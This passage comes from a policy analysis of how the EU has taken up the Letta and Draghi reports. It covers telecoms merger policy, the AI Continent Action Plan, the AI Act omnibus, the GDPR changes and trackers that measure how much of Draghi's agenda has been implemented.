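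Draghi proposes that competition authorities define telecoms markets at EU level and give more weight to merging companies' promises to innovate and invest. National regulators would set fewer rules in advance, and authorities would instead act against companies that abused a dominant position. Governments would harmonise their licences for spectrum, the radio frequencies that mobile networks use, and design their auctions in similar ways. He also wants the largest online platforms to share the cost of the networks that carry their traffic.

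One objection is that mergers leave customers with less choice and higher prices. Take a country with 2% of the EU's mobile customers and four operators of equal size. If two merge, the new company has half the national market but only 1% of the European one. An authority that looked at the EU as a whole might see no problem, yet customers in that country would have three operators to choose from instead of four. CER (2024), from the same think tank as Berg and Meyers, finds the case for more investment compelling but warns that some of Draghi's proposals risk making competition policy less predictable.

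Draghi argues that merger reviews should consider future innovation as well as today's prices. Two small operators that can't each afford a new network might be able to build one together, so a merger could give customers better service. But the merged company could also keep the extra profit instead of investing it. An authority can require the company to invest and fine it if it doesn't, but the authority can't easily bring back the lost competitor. Draghi calls the evidence that competition stimulates investment "overwhelming", and Letta's figures for China suggest that size alone doesn't lead companies to invest more.

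The order of the reforms therefore matters. With common spectrum licences and rules, an operator from a neighbouring country could enter the market and replace some of the competition lost through mergers. It would then make sense to judge mergers at EU level. But Gros observes that national authorities want to keep control of their telecoms networks. If the EU relaxed its merger policy while they kept that control, customers would lose a domestic competitor without gaining a foreign one.

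## How were the reports read together, and what has the EU done with them?

In October 2024, a month after Draghi presented his report, the EU's heads of state or government called for action on the challenges that he and Letta had identified. EU documents have often mentioned the reports together since then. Readers disagree about how well the two reports fit together, and the EU has turned few of their technology proposals into law.

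### One programme or two

The European Parliament's research service treats the reports as largely one programme. Ragonnaud, in *Deepening the single market*, finds that they "converge on many points" and that Draghi builds on Letta's analysis of the single market but has a broader scope. Both reports recommend deeper integration in finance, energy, telecoms, defence and space, and both mention common borrowing as a possible way to pay for shared needs. In September 2024, twenty member states welcomed the momentum from the two reports and asked the EU to put the single market at the centre of its competitiveness policy.

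Stefano Palmieri also finds considerable overlap, but sees two different strategies. He belongs to the Workers' Group of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), a body of employers, workers and civil society groups that advises the EU. In *Comparing EU regulations with those in the US or China*, he points to cohesion policy, the EU's support for poorer regions. Letta gives it a central role, so that all regions share the benefits of the single market. In Palmieri's view, Draghi implies that a more competitive EU would solve regional problems by itself. Palmieri objects that in many regions low competitiveness and disadvantage are the same problem.

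This difference matters for technology policy because people who agree with everything Ragonnaud lists could still disagree about where to build a new supercomputer. It would probably add most to the EU's total output in a city that already has many researchers and start-ups, but it would do more for cohesion in a city that has few.

Palmieri was one of three rapporteurs for the EESC's opinion, *Assessment of the Letta and Draghi reports*, which the committee adopted in February 2025 by 222 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The committee agrees that Europe must act urgently, but not at the expense of workers' rights, the environment or regional balance. The vote is weak evidence that the two strategies are compatible, because members didn't have to choose between these aims.

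### Two overloaded reports

Gros thinks both reports contain too many ideas to have much effect. He contrasts them with Lord Cockfield's 1985 plan for the single market and the Delors committee's 1989 report on monetary union, each of which had one central idea and led to a major step in integration. Business leaders also lobbied hard for the single market in the 1980s. Most large European industrial companies now sell more outside the EU than inside it, so they have less reason to lobby again.

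Draghi's report received far more attention than Letta's. By early 2025 the *Financial Times* had mentioned it over 200 times and Letta's about 50 times, though Letta's came out five months earlier. The Competitiveness Compass, the European Commission's January 2025 work plan, cites Draghi 15 times and Letta 3 times. Gros finds these citations too generic to link particular measures to either report. The Compass takes up the 28th regime, which both men proposed. It also takes up Draghi's innovation agency in general terms, but leaves out his €800 billion investment figure.

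Gros also complains that neither report has a concrete roadmap, while Ragonnaud writes that both have detailed ones, with actions up to 2029. Gros's complaint makes more sense as one about politics, because a list of actions doesn't show which governments would support them or what reluctant governments would get in return. He finds neither report helpful on these questions.

He published his review in July 2025, before the EU had adopted or even proposed several of the main laws that followed.

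### Computing power and industrial AI

The Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025. HCSS, a Dutch think tank, describes the plan as a decisive shift from regulation towards growth. Its centrepiece, InvestAI, aims to mobilise €200 billion of public and private money. The plan also provides for at least 15 "AI Factories" across 17 member states to give companies and researchers access to supercomputers for AI.

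Both reports asked for more shared computing power, which was already EU policy. They may have added urgency and ambition, but the Commission had announced AI Factories in its AI Innovation Package of January 2024, three months before Letta reported. The EU has also had a coordinated plan for AI since 2018. According to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, the plan's goal is to raise public and private investment to at least €20 billion a year by 2030.

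The Commission also wants larger computing centres called gigafactories. Von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe was planning seven, with about €30 billion of investment. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same day that the plan was stalling.

The Apply AI Strategy followed in October 2025 and covers the use of AI in industry and the public sector. It is the closest the EU has come to Draghi's plan for vertical AI, because it also works sector by sector. The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* reports that the strategy has led to dozens of funding calls worth up to €1 billion in total. The Commission also cites a "frontier AI grand challenge", a format that Draghi recommended. But his plan depends on rivals pooling their data, and funding calls alone don't make them do that.

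The Cloud and AI Development Act owes the most to Draghi's report. The Commission proposed it on 3 June 2026, although its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the evidence behind proposals, had issued a negative second opinion. The board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* records that opinion and another that allowed the Commission to proceed. The proposal was still going through the legislative process in mid-November. Members of the European Parliament said it should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

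Draghi justified the law mainly as a way to increase growth. The Commission now gives equal weight to a second problem, dependence on cloud and AI providers from outside the EU. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) connects the EU's pursuit of "digital sovereignty" to a geopolitical shift, and notes that critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory. If they are right, the proposal departs from Draghi's advice on one important point, since he wanted low barriers to digital trade with the United States.

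### The digital omnibus

Draghi's report asked the EU to simplify the AI Act, not to delay it. In September 2025, at a conference marking the report's first anniversary, he went further and called for a pause in the Act's rules on high-risk systems until their drawbacks were better understood. On 19 November the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of two laws, one to amend the AI Act and the other to amend the GDPR and related rules.

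The AI law took a little over seven months from proposal to adoption, compared with the average of 19 months that Draghi had criticised. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, adopted it on 29 June. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August, which probably explains the speed. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

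The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* sets out the main changes. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI used in employment and credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months. High-risk AI built into products has until 2 August 2028.

The law also deals with overlapping rules, Draghi's strongest complaint. If the law on medical devices, toys or lifts already contains AI requirements similar to those in the AI Act, the EU can limit how far the Act applies. A company whose AI adjusts a patient's dose might then have to meet one set of product requirements instead of two, although the GDPR would still cover the patient's data.

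The law delays the regulatory sandboxes that Draghi wanted, giving governments until August 2027 to set them up. Start-ups in countries without one will have to wait longer for supervised testing.

The GDPR changes have moved more slowly. Member states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 but still have to negotiate with Parliament. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and streamline the rules on AI training. In March, EU leaders had asked for agreement on all pending omnibus packages before the end of the year, according to the Council of the EU (2026).

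### The dispute over safeguards

Privacy groups object most strongly to the GDPR changes. Agence Europe's *‘omnibus’ simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework* reports that noyb called the original proposal "the biggest attack on privacy rights in years". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties worried that Chinese and American companies could misuse part of the proposal, although the policy is meant to help European companies catch up with them.

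Some of the criticism preceded changes and may have led to them. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomes a Council compromise that removed several of the changes it considered most dangerous, but it still wants the EU to reject the whole package. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, criticises the member states' October position for making data easier to use, often at the expense of data protection.

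These objections concern the omnibus more than the two reports, but Palmieri makes a broader argument that also applies to the reports. He thinks high economic, social and environmental standards are essential to the success of the EU's model, so he considers it a mistake to measure EU regulation against that of the United States or China. He argues that any simplification must still protect workers and consumers.

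The Council of the EU uses the reports to justify the omnibus. Its background to the AI law begins with EU leaders' response to Letta and Draghi in October 2024, followed by their call that November for a "simplification revolution". The Commission has since proposed ten omnibus packages. This is a reasonable account of how the simplification campaign began, since both men wanted simpler EU rules. But it also invokes Letta in support of delaying the AI Act, a law he welcomed in his report.

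Ministers reply that they are simplifying the rules without giving up protection. The AI law adds a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also shortens the grace period for making AI-generated content identifiable, from six months to three. Helen McEntee, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council on the GDPR changes, promised to maintain "high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

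The reply is convincing on duplicate requirements, which cost companies money without protecting anyone further, but weaker on the delay. A ban on sexual deepfakes does not help a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects in early 2027, before the high-risk rules apply. Training AI on more personal data also requires a choice between privacy and innovation, which Draghi's report mostly avoids.

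### Company law, telecoms and research

Letta and Draghi both joined the EU leaders' retreat on competitiveness in February 2026. The next month, the leaders approved a roadmap called "One Europe, One Market". *EU falls short on Draghi reform agenda, new report shows* (Vasques, 2026) reports that the roadmap requires agreement on several reforms by the end of the year, including capital markets reform.

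The roadmap also includes the long-debated 28th regime, under the name "EU Inc." Gros was sceptical partly because nobody had worked out in enough detail how it would interact with the 27 national systems. A political deadline doesn't solve that problem, and the easiest way to meet the deadline may be to leave difficult areas, such as tax and employment, under national law.

Letta and Draghi also wanted a more integrated telecoms market, which the Commission had proposed in a white paper in February 2024, before either report. The Commission's planned law for this is the Digital Networks Act. Nestoras (2026), in *Competitiveness the European Way*, still listed it as upcoming legislation in March 2026 and thought its value would depend on whether it integrated national markets and gave companies a reason to invest for the long term.

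The Commission intends to write Letta's fifth freedom into law through a European Research Area Act. The EU treaties already provide for such an area, so the act will add little unless it gives researchers or companies rights they can enforce.

### How much of Draghi's report has the EU carried out?

Nestoras's study gives the most detailed count for technology. It uses December 2025 data from the European Policy Innovation Council (EPIC), a Brussels think tank that tracks 383 measures from the Draghi report but does not track Letta's. Nestoras selects 27 of these measures, on AI and advanced technologies. EPIC counts a measure as implemented only if a binding legal framework is in place and working. It counts a measure as partially implemented if the EU has delivered some of it, and as in progress if there is only political commitment or preparation.

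| Type of measure | Implemented | Partially implemented | In progress | Not implemented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building capacity, such as computing, chips and skills | 2 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 17 |
| Rules and market integration | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Use of the technology | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 2 | 4 | 18 | 3 | 27 |

Nestoras concludes that the EU is better at building capacity than at helping companies use it across borders. The individual measures fit that pattern but suggest a narrower conclusion. Both implemented measures and three of the four partially implemented ones concern semiconductors, and the other concerns faster permitting. No measure specifically about AI had got beyond "in progress". One of the two implemented measures, central EU funding for chips, rests on the Chips Act, which the EU adopted in 2023, a year before Draghi reported. A tracker of this kind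 measures how closely EU policy matches the report, not how much the report influenced it.

Some of EPIC's judgements are strict. It lists Draghi's priorities for vertical AI as not implemented, on the grounds that no integrated strategy exists to create demand for the technology. The Commission had published the Apply AI Strategy two months earlier, and an assessor who gave credit for it could reasonably have chosen "in progress". The data also predate the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act and the adoption of the AI omnibus.

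Several of the unfinished measures concern the single market. For example, the EU has no "passport" that would let an approved cloud provider sell in every member state, and it has not fully harmonised its AI sandboxes. Even a study that leaves Letta out therefore finds the fragmentation he described, which supports Ragonnaud's view that the two programmes belong together.

Other trackers cover Draghi's whole report. *Implementing the Draghi Report*, by the French think tank Institut Montaigne, compares 567 recommendations with measures taken up to 1 May 2026 and puts the implementation rate at 30%. This challenges the common belief that almost nothing has happened. EPIC's first audit, in September 2025, found that the EU had fully implemented only 11% of 383 measures.

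The two figures differ more than the underlying findings do, because Institut Montaigne's 30% includes partial credit. It scores each recommendation by how closely the EU's action matches it, and gives complex recommendations a different weight. EPIC's share rises to 31% if partially implemented measures are counted along with fully implemented ones. Institut Montaigne also finds that most of the progress came from less cumbersome actions led by the Commission. The remaining recommendations are likely to be harder to implement, because more of them need agreement between governments and Parliament.

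A third tracker, from the Joint European Disruptive Initiative (JEDI), put implementation at 26% in September 2026. As Vasques reports, it found that the EU had fully carried out none of 30 key policies. The score was 25% for defence, space and AI together and 21% for research and skills. JEDI concludes that the EU is moving too slowly to keep pace with the world, whereas Institut Montaigne, which compares progress with the timetable in Draghi's report, finds it broadly on schedule. The EU could meet that timetable and still fall further behind its competitors.

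### AI at the Dublin meeting

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. According to Stanciuc, the invited speakers were Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. António Costa, the president of the European Council, called for faster adoption of AI, less dependence on others and more public and private investment. Draghi had recommended all of this two years earlier, but Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) on the meeting mentions neither report, though leaders may have referred to them in private.

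Von der Leyen told the leaders that Europe needed at least €500 billion of investment for its wider goal of technological sovereignty, and promised a financing proposal. The Commission had avoided Draghi's €800 billion figure in its 2025 work plan, so her figure is a return to large investment targets, this time for technology alone. Gros's question about which projects the money would pay for will apply to her figure too.

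The leaders also discussed AI safety, which neither Letta nor Draghi had made a priority. Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation, and said the EU would return to the subject in February 2027.
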